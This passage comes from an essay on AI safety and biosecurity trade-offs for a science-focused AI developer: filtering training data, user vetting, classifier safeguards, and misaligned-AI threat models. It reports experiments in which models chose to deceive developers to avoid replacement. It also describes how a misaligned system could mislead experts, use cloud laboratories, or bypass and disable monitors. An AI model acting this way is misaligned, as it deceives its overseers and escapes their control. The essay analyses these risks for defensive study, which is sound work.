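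They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as deceiving its developers to avoid replacement. The added documents described situations similar to some of the scenarios but not the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios similar to the added documents | Other scenarios |
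|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The benefit persisted through the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. After that training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by up to four percentage points.

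However, after the same later training, the model whose early training included extra documents about badly behaved AI was better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, withholding a subject could sometimes make a problem harder to correct.

These results qualify the earlier claim that the choice of fields mainly affects what a system can do rather than what it aims at. Training text can evidently change how a model behaves, at least when the text is about AI systems. Psychiatry papers are not about AI systems, and nothing in the experiment suggests that leaving them out would make a model more honest.

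*Alignment Pretraining* is only indirect evidence about removing knowledge of people, because all four models were trained on hundreds of billions of words by and about humans. It also measured which option a model picked, while the argument for withholding psychology concerns whether a model could deceive someone if it tried. A model that always picked the honest option could still be very good at predicting what its operators will believe.

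### Why pathogens are easier to leave out than people

None of the experiments described here removed human psychology from the training data. Removing it would probably be much harder than removing pathogens.

Pathogen data is a small, labelled part of biological data, so the BDL tiers can leave most biological data unrestricted. Text about dangerous biology is harder to separate from other text, but even a filter designed to remove too much kept more than 90% of documents.

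Knowledge of human minds has no such boundary. People wrote nearly all the text on the web, usually to inform, persuade, amuse or impress others, and a model has to learn something about their aims to predict their next word. A recipe shows what its author expects a cook to forget. Even a bug report that never mentions psychology often shows an annoyed person trying to stay polite.

Filtering worked well for hazardous biology, but other researchers who filtered out toxic text had mixed results, and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents. They suspect it works less well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because a model doesn't need precise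 knowledge to show them.

An AI's model of humans seems to contain both kinds of thing. Loss aversion is a precise finding with its own literature, which a filter could remove. But the AI could still learn to exploit the same weakness from advertisements that warn of a last chance to buy, or from many arguments about refunds. It might be good at this without knowing the effect's name or size.

As a rough guide to scale, *Alignment Pretraining* flagged 9.3% of its main training data to remove most discussion of AI, a fairly narrow topic. A filter for everything that reveals how people think would have to flag most of the rest. It would leave roughly the training data of a biological model, such as DNA sequences, instrument readings and formal proofs, perhaps with scientific facts translated out of prose as MIRI proposes.

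A developer can leave out pathogens by removing a small part of a full dataset. Leaving out knowledge about people requires building the dataset from nothing and adding only approved material, so only a company that works this way has much to gain from leaving out psychiatry.

The company could test this at modest cost by training two small models on scientific papers and measurements from its chosen fields, and giving only one of them psychiatry and the behavioural parts of neuroscience and epidemiology. It could then compare how well they predict what a person in a story believes, or which of two arguments an engineer will find more convincing. If the two models did equally well, the traces that authors leave in their papers would matter more than the subject, and ranking fields by psychological entanglement would be much less useful in practice. The ESM-2 results are a reason for caution,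 since two small models might do equally badly at a task that larger ones would learn.

Some of the knowledge that would help a misaligned system is as easy to separate out as virology. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Tice and colleagues also mention detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect monitoring. This knowledge is precise and technical and comes from a fairly small literature, so a filter should work well on it if O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is right.

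Removing papers on AI deception from the training data would barely affect the model's understanding of people, but it would take away some of the facts most useful for getting past a particular set of safeguards. A life-science company would also lose very little, because designing an enzyme doesn't require those papers. A developer that wants its AI to help with safety research would lose much more, because its researchers would want the AI to have read them.

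## Controlling who may use the knowledge

The company may not have to leave out virology. It could train its AI on all ten fields but let only vetted scientists use the AI's knowledge of the dangerous ones. This deals with one of the company's two fears much better than the other.

### Why vetting helps against misuse but not misalignment

A developer can reduce misuse by choosing who may use a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people want to use a model for biology and 20 of them mean harm. If vetting turns away 90% of those 20 and 10% of everyone else, it admits two dangerous users and about 90,000 honest ones. Leaving virology out of the training data might also stop those two, but it would leave everyone else without any help from the model with virology.

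Vetting users does not limit the model's knowledge of people. A model that can predict which arguments will convince a tired engineer can do so even if the engineer has a clean record. If the model in the example were deceptive, it could deceive all 90,000 honest users.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is only for vetted organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reports testing the alignment of Mythos 5 and infers that Fable 5's will be similar because the underlying model is the same. It could not make the same inference about misuse, which depends on who is asking and what the safeguards allow.

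Knowledge of human minds is also much harder to restrict to approved users than knowledge of virology. Most people never need expert help with viruses, so a developer can withhold it with little loss to them. But an AI needs some understanding of people to work out what almost any user wants, so a developer can't reserve that understanding for a few thousand approved accounts.

Vetting reduces the number of people a deceptive system can reach, and specialists may catch scientific errors that others would miss. However, specialists also have laboratories, which is a disadvantage if the system itself is the danger.

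Vetting does not prevent misuse when the dangerous person has good credentials. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory carried out the 2001 anthrax attack that killed five Americans, although a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. Such a person would probably have passed any check of employer and qualifications. The users in the five worrying cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 were also scientists. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring users after approving them.

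### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. Classifiers checked both requests and answers. When one detected biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further because it worried that well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's models outperformed specialised protein models, although they had not been trained specifically for the task.

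Anthropic said the safeguards as a whole, which also cover computer security, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Because most sessions have nothing to do with biology, the average could be that low even if virologists were blocked in nearly every session.

The launch drew a backlash, which pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* connects to the rerouting of questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. But Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics mainly objected to a hidden limit on help with advanced AI development, which Anthropic soon agreed to make visible. The biology limit had been visible from the start.

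Life scientists also had reason to complain. Dennis, Harwood and Smith's *First Take* (2026), a note from the consultancy Gartner, told technology chiefs in the life sciences to expect widespread lockouts. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reported that harmless requests set off Fable 5's safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) sorts requests into harmful ones, dual-use ones, and harmless ones that look similar enough to be blocked as a precaution. The new classifier still blocked the first two groups but let through many more of the third. Fable 5 could now help with laboratory results, symptoms, biology lessons and more clinical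 work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic says the update cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model takes over, by about 85%. But as the trade magazine R&D World points out, Anthropic has not published the absolute rate of false alarms or the mix of questions it tested, so it is unclear how often harmless questions still trigger the safeguard. The update also mostly helps patients, students and doctors, because the safeguard still blocks virologists' ordinary work.

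Anthropic has a good reason not to rely only on finer distinctions within professional research. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic parts of snake venom. An honest researcher and an attacker might ask a question in the same words, and even a better classifier couldn't tell them apart from the text alone. At some point, the developer has to find out who is asking.

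### Access for vetted life scientists

Anthropic controls who may use its models for more advanced biology through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved professionals get Claude models with safeguards that allow more biology, while the other safeguards stay on. When Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had developed the programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants. At the time, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and R&D World described the programme as invitation-only.

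By November, when Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 as Anthropic's best generally available model, the programme had grown and life-science organisations could apply to join. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the safeguards still send many biology requests to Opus 5, and researchers whose legitimate work they hinder can still ask for adjusted safeguards.

Sending biology requests to a weaker model works only if that model stays well behind the stronger one. In Anthropic's benchmark results, Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1% on designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, while Opus 5.5, a cheaper model for everyday work, scores 82.6% with its safeguards off. Fable's biology requests go to the older Opus 5, which is presumably further behind, but the small gap between the two newer models suggests that Anthropic will soon need strong biology safeguards on its ordinary models too.

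Anthropic restricts nearly the opposite of what Hubinger's STEM AI proposal would restrict. A STEM AI would work on proteins and learn as little as possible about people. Fable 5.2 will discuss a user's grief, marriage or fear of surgery, but it hands over many questions about designing a molecule. Protein engineering, which ranks lowest of the ten fields on psychological entanglement, is among the subjects Anthropic restricts most.

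Each line makes sense for the risk it addresses. Anthropic's classifiers exist to stop people from misusing biology, so they don't need to block psychiatry. But a company that copied Fable's safeguards for its own scientific AI would do nothing about the danger that STEM AI is meant to reduce.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has built a separate model for life scientists and vets the organisations that want to use it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model on 16 April, initially for qualified business customers in the United States. It is meant for tasks such as reviewing evidence, planning experiments and interpreting genetic data. In a test on unpublished RNA sequences, the best of the model's ten attempts at predicting what a sequence does ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. This score slightly overstates the model's practical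 ability, since a scientist using it wouldn't know in advance which attempt was best.

To be eligible for access, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight that prevent misuse, and limit use to approved people in a secure setting. OpenAI thus leaves part of the vetting to its customers, who know their own staff much better than it does. On 11 September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

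In May, OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for vetted developers to use the model to build defences against outbreaks and attacks. The first participants include a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI also gave access to selected US government and allied teams, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which aims to speed up vaccine development and was then dealing with an Ebola outbreak.

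These programmes show that if the company left virology out of the training data, its model could do little for people who screen DNA orders or design vaccines. These people are among the users who could do most to reduce the risk of an attack.

OpenAI says in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it can narrow or revoke access after approving it, and that approved uses do not include designing or planning dangerous gain-of-function research. That exclusion goes further than US policy, which mostly does not restrict purely computational work. Being able to revoke access is also a big advantage over publishing a model, because a developer that discovers a mistake can still correct it.

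### Bringing the code to the data

Controls on a finished model don't help if anyone can download the dangerous data and train another. A secure research environment keeps the data on protected computers, and approved researchers send their code to it. They typically write and test the code on artificial records, the environment runs it on the real ones, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a British platform, already lets researchers study patients' medical records in roughly this way.

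The same arrangement could suit the riskier BDL tiers. Suppose a team wants to know whether a vaccine still works against new variants of a virus. It could send in a program that compares the variants and get back a table of how well the vaccine performs against each, without holding a copy of the measurements. If the team later lost its approval, the owner of the data would not have to trust it to delete a copy, as they would if the team had downloaded the data.

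Training an AI model this way is harder because staff would have to check the model itself before releasing it. They can read a table of twenty numbers and judge whether it reveals too much, but they can't do that with three billion parameters. A model trained on restricted data may have learned the ability that the restriction was meant to contain, even if it never reproduces any of the records. The model would therefore have to stay inside too, with approved users sending it questions and someone checking the answers. That brings back the problem with Fable's classifiers, because the checker has to tell useful answers from dangerous ones.

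Secure environments are also expensive and slow to work in. They would have to provide the large amount of specialised computing needed to train a large model, and every check delays somebody's work. The expense and delay seem reasonable for a narrow band of data about dangerous viruses, but would be wasteful for most of biology.

### Lost research

Access controls mainly hinder people who would never hurt anyone. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on designing proteins that bind to 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical in the field. At those rates, a laboratory that needs ten working designs would need to make and test about 20 with Mythos 5.1 and between 67 and 100 with typical methods. This difference probably overstates what an unapproved laboratory loses, because it can still use other tools and the weaker Claude model. But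 for a small group with one technician, even half of that difference could decide whether a project is worth starting.

The safeguards can also interrupt work that isn't itself sensitive. According to an Anthropic help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A historian of medicine who uploads an old virology paper might trigger them without asking anything about virology. Checking files is sensible, because an attacker could otherwise hide a request in a document, but it is a nuisance when an AI is supposed to read the scientific literature.

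Small organisations probably have the most trouble qualifying for access. A large drug company has a compliance department that can document its oversight and security, while a university group with equally good intentions may have no one to do this. OpenAI invites academic and nonprofit teams to apply to its biodefence programme and sponsors their access, which lowers their costs but doesn't necessarily reduce the paperwork.

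Access control lets a vetted scientist get help that data exclusion would deny to everybody. If the company expects most of its users to be established research institutes, access control will usually hold back less research than leaving the field out of the training data. It has less of an advantage for a product aimed at millions of students and hobbyists, because the company couldn't vet them all and most would never get access to the restricted abilities.

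### A new outbreak

Delay matters most at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* tests the BDL proposal against the events of early 2020. Chinese and Australian scientists published the virus's genome around 11 January. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

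If the proposal's exemption for significant outbreaks had depended on that declaration, it would have taken effect more than two weeks after Moderna finished designing its vaccine. The vaccine would not necessarily have been two weeks late, because a developer with existing approval could have started at once, and the genome would probably have fallen into the least restricted of the four controlled tiers.

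The exemption also covers only the pathogen behind the outbreak, but Moderna moved quickly partly because of earlier work on related coronaviruses. In the next pandemic, some of the similar help may come from new data on related viruses, and that data would stay restricted unless officials extended the exemption to it.

Approving people before an outbreak would avoid much of the delay. CEPI's scientists, for example, have access to GPT-Rosalind and don't need to apply in the middle of an emergency. But in 2020 many researchers who had never worked on coronaviruses switched to them within weeks, and a list drawn up in advance would have missed a lot of them. A sensible exemption would therefore let officials approve new teams provisionally within a day or two and review them properly afterwards. This might let in some unsuitable people, but that risk seems worth taking when a virus is already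 spreading, though less so for data on how to make the virus more dangerous.

### Who decides who may do science

Access control gives whoever runs it a great deal of power over research. If a private developer has the best scientific AI, it can decide which laboratories work faster, and a laboratory it rejects may have no equally good alternative.

The developer may also compete with the biologists who apply for access. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that Anthropic had set up its own laboratory. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model had sped up parts of its internal experts' drug design work about tenfold, and that nine of 14 protein targets had produced strong candidates, which it was investigating. Most outside biologists couldn't use the same model without the biology safeguards. A rejected applicant would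 have reason to wonder whether Anthropic restricted biology to protect its own drug programme. None of this shows that it did, and the danger of misuse is a sufficient explanation.

Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made a similar objection to Fable 5's limits on AI research. He argued that Anthropic could use its best model for work it hindered others from doing, which would widen the gap between them. The argument is weaker for biology, where the danger of mass casualties is easier to explain and Anthropic has a programme for giving outsiders access. It is still a good reason not to let the people who run the drug programme decide who gets access.

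Outsiders can't easily check whether the restrictions are the right size. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, notes that the company had not disclosed any independent evaluation of those risks, although it gave outside groups a near-final model to test for some other risks. Without an outside check, restrictions that are too loose or that block research for no good reason could go unnoticed.

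Letting a government decide who gets access creates other problems. Three days after the June launch, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a set of US organisations later regained access to Mythos 5 with the government's approval. A virologist in Kenya or Brazil may need the model as much as one in Boston, but the US government has less reason to prioritise foreign applicants.

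The company could reduce these worries by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for each refusal and letting an independent panel hear appeals. Someone would still have to refuse some people, but a panel that sells no drugs would be easier to trust with that decision.

### Models that nobody can gate

These safeguards work only while the provider controls the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers without identity checks or classifiers. Most of the highest-risk biological tools in RAND's index are already open source, so vetting can't restrict who uses them.

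People can also copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting its answers on a large scale and using them to train another model. They can then release that model without safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect distillation as well as dangerous biology, and it tightened the protections with Fable 5.1. Restricting biology answers to vetted users makes distillation harder, because someone who gets only the weaker model's answers can't use them to copy much of what the stronger one can do.

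OpenAI expects biological abilities to keep spreading, and says it wants to build defences with trusted partners before less responsible people can use similar tools for harm. On this view, access control mainly gives defenders time. The value of this delay depends on how quickly open models catch up and on what defenders do in the meantime. A year's delay could save many lives if DNA companies use it to improve their screening and laboratories use it to prepare vaccines.

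A company that intends to publish its model's weights cannot vet users, so the main protection it can build into the model is to exclude sensitive data from training, though later training can partly undo this. A company that keeps its weights private can vet users, exclude data, or do both. For example, it could train its general model without the most sensitive viral data and let vetted users consult a second model, trained on that data, in a secure environment. The second model would be no safer than any other if it were misaligned, but far fewer people could misuse it.

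## When a misaligned system also knows how pathogens work

The company has so far rated each field twice, once for what it would teach an AI about people and once for what it would let a person do. If the AI itself is the attacker, the two ratings are not independent. To harm people with a pathogen, a misaligned system would need biology to design it and people or machines to make it. Knowledge of human minds could help it get people to cooperate, so each kind of knowledge makes the other more dangerous.

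### Four combinations of knowledge

The table compares four systems, assuming each is misaligned, very capable in the subjects it knows, and able to produce only text and data unless someone connects it to something else.

| What the system knows | What it could do by itself | What it would need from people or machines |
|---|---|---|
| People only | Deceive its operators, manipulate users and hide its own activity | A biologist or a biological model, if it had a use for a pathogen |
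| Pathogens only | Produce a dangerous design, or a bad design for a medicine | A person or an automated laboratory to make the design |
| Both | Produce a dangerous design and work out whom to mislead about it | The same physical work, which it would be better at obtaining |
| Neither | Give bad answers about crops or enzymes | Nearly everything |

A misaligned system that knows about people but not biology can still do plenty of harm, since it could talk its operators into giving it money, computers or more freedom. To make a pathogen, it would have to get the science from an expert, who would probably notice what the questions were leading to. A system that also knew the science could give the expert a plausible reason for each request.

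The system that knows about neither human minds nor pathogens is the safest of the four, but it isn't harmless. It could still have dangerous skills that depend on neither subject, such as copying itself to new computers, and it might learn about either subject later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned system has a 10% chance of producing a workable design if it understands pathogens and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. It then has a 20% chance of getting the design made if it understands people and a 1% chance if it doesn't. If the two steps are independent, the chance of completing both is 0.001% for a system that understands neither, 0.02% for people only, 0.1% for pathogens only and 2% for both. Teaching the system about pathogens therefore raises the chance by about 0.1 percentage points if it doesn't understand people and by about 2 points, or 20 times as much, if it does.

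So the company can't give virology a fixed score for misalignment risk, because that risk depends on what else the AI has learned. The example covers only harm from pathogens, though, and much of what people fear from a manipulative system has nothing to do with biology.

### Pathogens without people

Of the four systems, the one with knowledge of pathogens but not of human minds matters most to the company, because a developer who followed the argument against human models and ignored biosecurity would build roughly that system.

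One argument for thinking such a system fairly safe is that its designs can't infect anyone unless people order materials and do the laboratory work. Without a model of human minds, the system would be bad at persuading them to do this or at making a dangerous design look innocent. It may also have no reason to attack people, because a model trained on viral proteins learns a lot about human cells but might not learn that people can switch it off.

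However, a laboratory that buys a protein-design model already intends to make what the model designs, so the system doesn't have to persuade anyone. Testing protects the laboratory, and knowing which tests it runs takes knowledge of biology as much as psychology. This route seems more likely to produce a harmful medicine than a pandemic, since a team that asked for an enzyme would notice if it got a virus.

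A system that doesn't understand people can still help a malicious user, who doesn't need persuading. It may even be easier to misuse, because it can't tell a suspicious request from an honest one. A general language model can notice that a user seems angry or is lying about their job. The company could put a separate filter in front of its biological model, but the filter would need the knowledge of people that the model lacks.

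A misaligned system could also use machines instead of persuading people. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI scientists connected to such laboratories may let untrusted people run experiments without hands-on laboratory skill. The same connection could help an untrustworthy AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect a misaligned system more capable than humans to eventually act through advanced robots, but to use people or simpler remote-controlled machines until then.

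AI is already good at the programming part of this work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on writing code for robots that measure and mix liquids, and every agent beat the median human expert. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that in three laboratory checks, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed such a robot to assemble DNA. The review also describes BioMARS, a system of AI agents with a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

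Those tasks are routine, which makes them the easiest to automate. According to the same review, there is no known published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. In early 2026, Transformer reported that some bioengineering work, including protein synthesis, still involved too many complicated steps to automate fully.

Cloud laboratories also have staff, who can ask customers who they are and what an experiment is for. A system that knew nothing about people would probably answer badly, so its ignorance still provides some protection as long as staff screen customers. That protection would disappear if laboratories replaced the staff with a form that any program could fill in.

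For now, a misaligned system that understands only pathogens is probably much less dangerous than one that also understands people. But the difference depends on how hard it is to get physical work done, which the company doesn't control. In the invented example, suppose an automated laboratory gives every system a 20% chance of getting a design made, whatever it knows about people. The danger from the pathogens-only system then rises from 0.1% to 2%, the same as for the system that knows both, and leaving out psychiatry no longer helps against this threat.

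### Connecting a general agent to a biological model

A general agent that has learned psychology from the web can use a model trained only on biological sequences as a tool. The combined system can then draw on both subjects, even though neither model was trained on both.

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer in early 2026 that he expects this to become the normal way of working over the next few years, with people sending their biology questions to AI agents that call a set of narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Such agents would meet an obvious demand. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's public database and understood little of the results.

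In April 2026, OpenAI released a free life-sciences plugin that connects Codex, its coding agent, to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. The plugin covers subjects such as human genetics, protein structure and evidence from clinical studies. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind to vetted organisations, but anyone can use the plugin with OpenAI's general models.

The plugin shows how little work it takes to connect a model that has knowledge of people to biology tools. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested could already carry out the first steps with such tools. The plugin doesn't bypass the restrictions on GPT-Rosalind, because the databases were already public and the general models have their own safeguards.

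Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that an agent combined with a biological tool may have abilities that are hard to see when evaluators test each part alone. A company could therefore correctly find that its protein model can't deceive anyone, yet learn very little about the system its customers will build. In that system, a general agent decides what to ask the protein model and what to tell the user about the answers. If the agent is misaligned, the protein model's lack of knowledge about people won't stop the agent from deceiving the user.

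Separation still has one advantage, because an agent that has to call another model about virology leaves a record of every question, while an agent that learned virology in training can reason about it without consulting anything. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers look for warning signs across tool calls, code and data access, since a single exchange may show nothing unusual. A monitor could notice, for example, that an agent assigned to summarise hospital records has started sending questions about viral proteins.

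This works only if the agent can't get around the monitor. The Forum cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It is also concerned that agents could rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or help users restore an ability that the developer had filtered out. A company can put the checks where a customer's agent can't edit them if it runs its biological model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model.

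Developers could add another check at the point where an agent sends a design to a laboratory. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes that an independent AI overseer screen designs before they reach a cloud laboratory. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, also gives priority to screening at this point, together with human oversight that can reliably override the agent. It notes that when agents act across several institutions, it may be unclear who is accountable for a decision. The firm that trained the biological model, the firm that supplied the agent and the laboratory that ran the experiment could each assume that another had checked the design.

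### Powerful technology without safer AI

A science model could make the world less safe even if it never deceived anyone or helped an attacker. Hubinger warns that because a STEM AI couldn't help with alignment, it could create what he calls a vulnerable world situation, in which the technology it produces makes advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be safe.

The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

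Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Few states have real nuclear weapons, in large part because the weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. The physicists who discovered the chain reaction didn't know in advance that the weapons would be so hard to build. If they had been easy to build, Bostrom thinks, even a government that understood the danger would have struggled to keep the method secret or to confiscate the world's glass and batteries.

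Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

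Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he questions whether technology is making the world more vulnerable to this kind of destruction, and warns against relying too much on governance to prevent it. That warning deserves weight, because Bostrom's general remedy includes constant surveillance of everybody, which could do terrible harm if the wrong people controlled it.

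Hubinger's version is about AI, and it applies only weakly to the company because new enzymes and vaccines don't make it much easier to build a dangerous AI. It would apply more strongly to a STEM AI that designed computer chips. He also suggests, as a reason for optimism, that the profits and influence from a STEM AI could support a great deal of work on aligning other systems.

Hubinger suggests that using the AI for science that might help with alignment could also reduce the problem. His example is whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. He is unsure whether this is possible or would help. It also fits badly with the reason for building a STEM AI, since copying a human brain would take a lot of neuroscience, the second most revealing of the company's ten fields.

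For a life-science company, the more relevant black ball would be biological. One of Bostrom's examples is a discovery in synthetic biology that lets individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with easily obtained materials. He thinks narrower measures could partly protect against this, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. These measures would help whether the dangerous discovery came from a person, an obedient AI or a misaligned one.

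### Whether faster biology is dangerous in itself

After an AI model makes a biological discovery, scientists publish it, others build on it, and eventually an attacker can read it without using an AI.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, a 2026 forum post, argues that AI would speed up ordinary biology even if every model refused to help with weapons and nobody could trick one into it. If AI packed a hundred years of progress into ten, a malicious scientist in 2036 could draw on knowledge that nobody would otherwise have had until 2126. The post argues that it seems impossible to advance biology without humanity also learning the parts needed to make pathogens.

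The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues more generally in *ASI existential risk* that deep understanding of reality is unavoidably dual-use. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. He therefore thinks the amount of power such understanding creates matters more than whether humans or a rogue AI control it.

The usual reply is that defences improve too. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response, and admits that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions. A biological threat can be stopped at several stages. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article by engineers who work on vaccine manufacturing and health security, points out that a digital design still has to be turned into physical genetic material, then assembled and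 tested. Public health agencies are also getting better at detecting pathogens that get through. A British programme analyses genetic material from samples to detect pathogens without having to know in advance which ones to look for.

Commenters on the forum post raised the same objection. One said the post assumes AI will speed up biology but not the systems for managing it. Another pointed to computer security, where developers gave defenders early access to a powerful model so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

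The comparison with computer security is probably too hopeful. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in days, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, but the first volunteer received a dose two months later, so an AI that cut the design time to two minutes would hardly have changed that date.

Timing matters even if defence eventually wins. As an invented example, suppose amateurs can normally use a dangerous technique 20 years after experts foresee it, and governments need five years to agree on a safeguard, so it arrives 15 years early. If AI shortens the 20 years to two and governments still need five, the safeguard arrives three years late. According to Gavi's article, countries are very unequally prepared, and a pathogen can enter through the least prepared of them.

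This makes a good case for speeding up protective work first, but a weaker one for slowing all of biology. The forum post's claim that the dangerous parts can't be separated looks too strong. The experiments by Maiwald and colleagues with ESM-2 suggest that knowing a family of viruses well depends heavily on data about that family, and human researchers need measurements too. An AI that explains how human viruses evade immunity might bring a biological weapon much closer than one that makes crops more resistant to drought, which brings it very little closer, even if the company trusts all its users. For the most hazardous fields, the company therefore has to consider what will happen to the results as well as who may use the model. It could, for example, use its model to detect outbreaks before using it to study what makes viruses spread.

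### How better alignment can make misuse easier

If the company could make its AI reliably do what people want, it would no longer have to worry about what a hostile system might do with virology, but it would have more reason to worry about what people might do with the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain how particular alignment methods could make a system easier both to steer and to misuse.

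One alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Developers usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to everyone, including attackers. Harmlessness is meant to keep it from helping attackers, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. A second method, representation engineering, changes patterns inside the model and can make it more or less honest, for example.

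Corrigibility, which many safety researchers want, has a similar drawback. A corrigible system lets people change its goals, which is valuable if the goals are wrong, but whoever gains control of the system can also give it worse ones.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still think the trade-off between alignment and misuse is contingent, meaning that better alignment doesn't have to lead to more misuse. They disagree with some earlier writers, who thought the dilemma followed from the definition of alignment because an aligned AI does what its operators want, including terrible things for terrible operators. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If an AI served the interests of everybody who could be harmed, there would be no victims outside the group it serves. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to seize power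 without being a convenient tool for someone who wants to. They conclude that researchers have to investigate the trade-off for each alignment method and each way of releasing a model, and they accept that their own conclusions about current methods are speculative.

Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment work makes AI products more attractive, which speeds up the arrival of dangerously powerful systems. His example is human feedback, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success. This account of what happened is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the company should prefer a badly aligned model. Its users would still have a system they couldn't trust, and a rival could sell them a better one.

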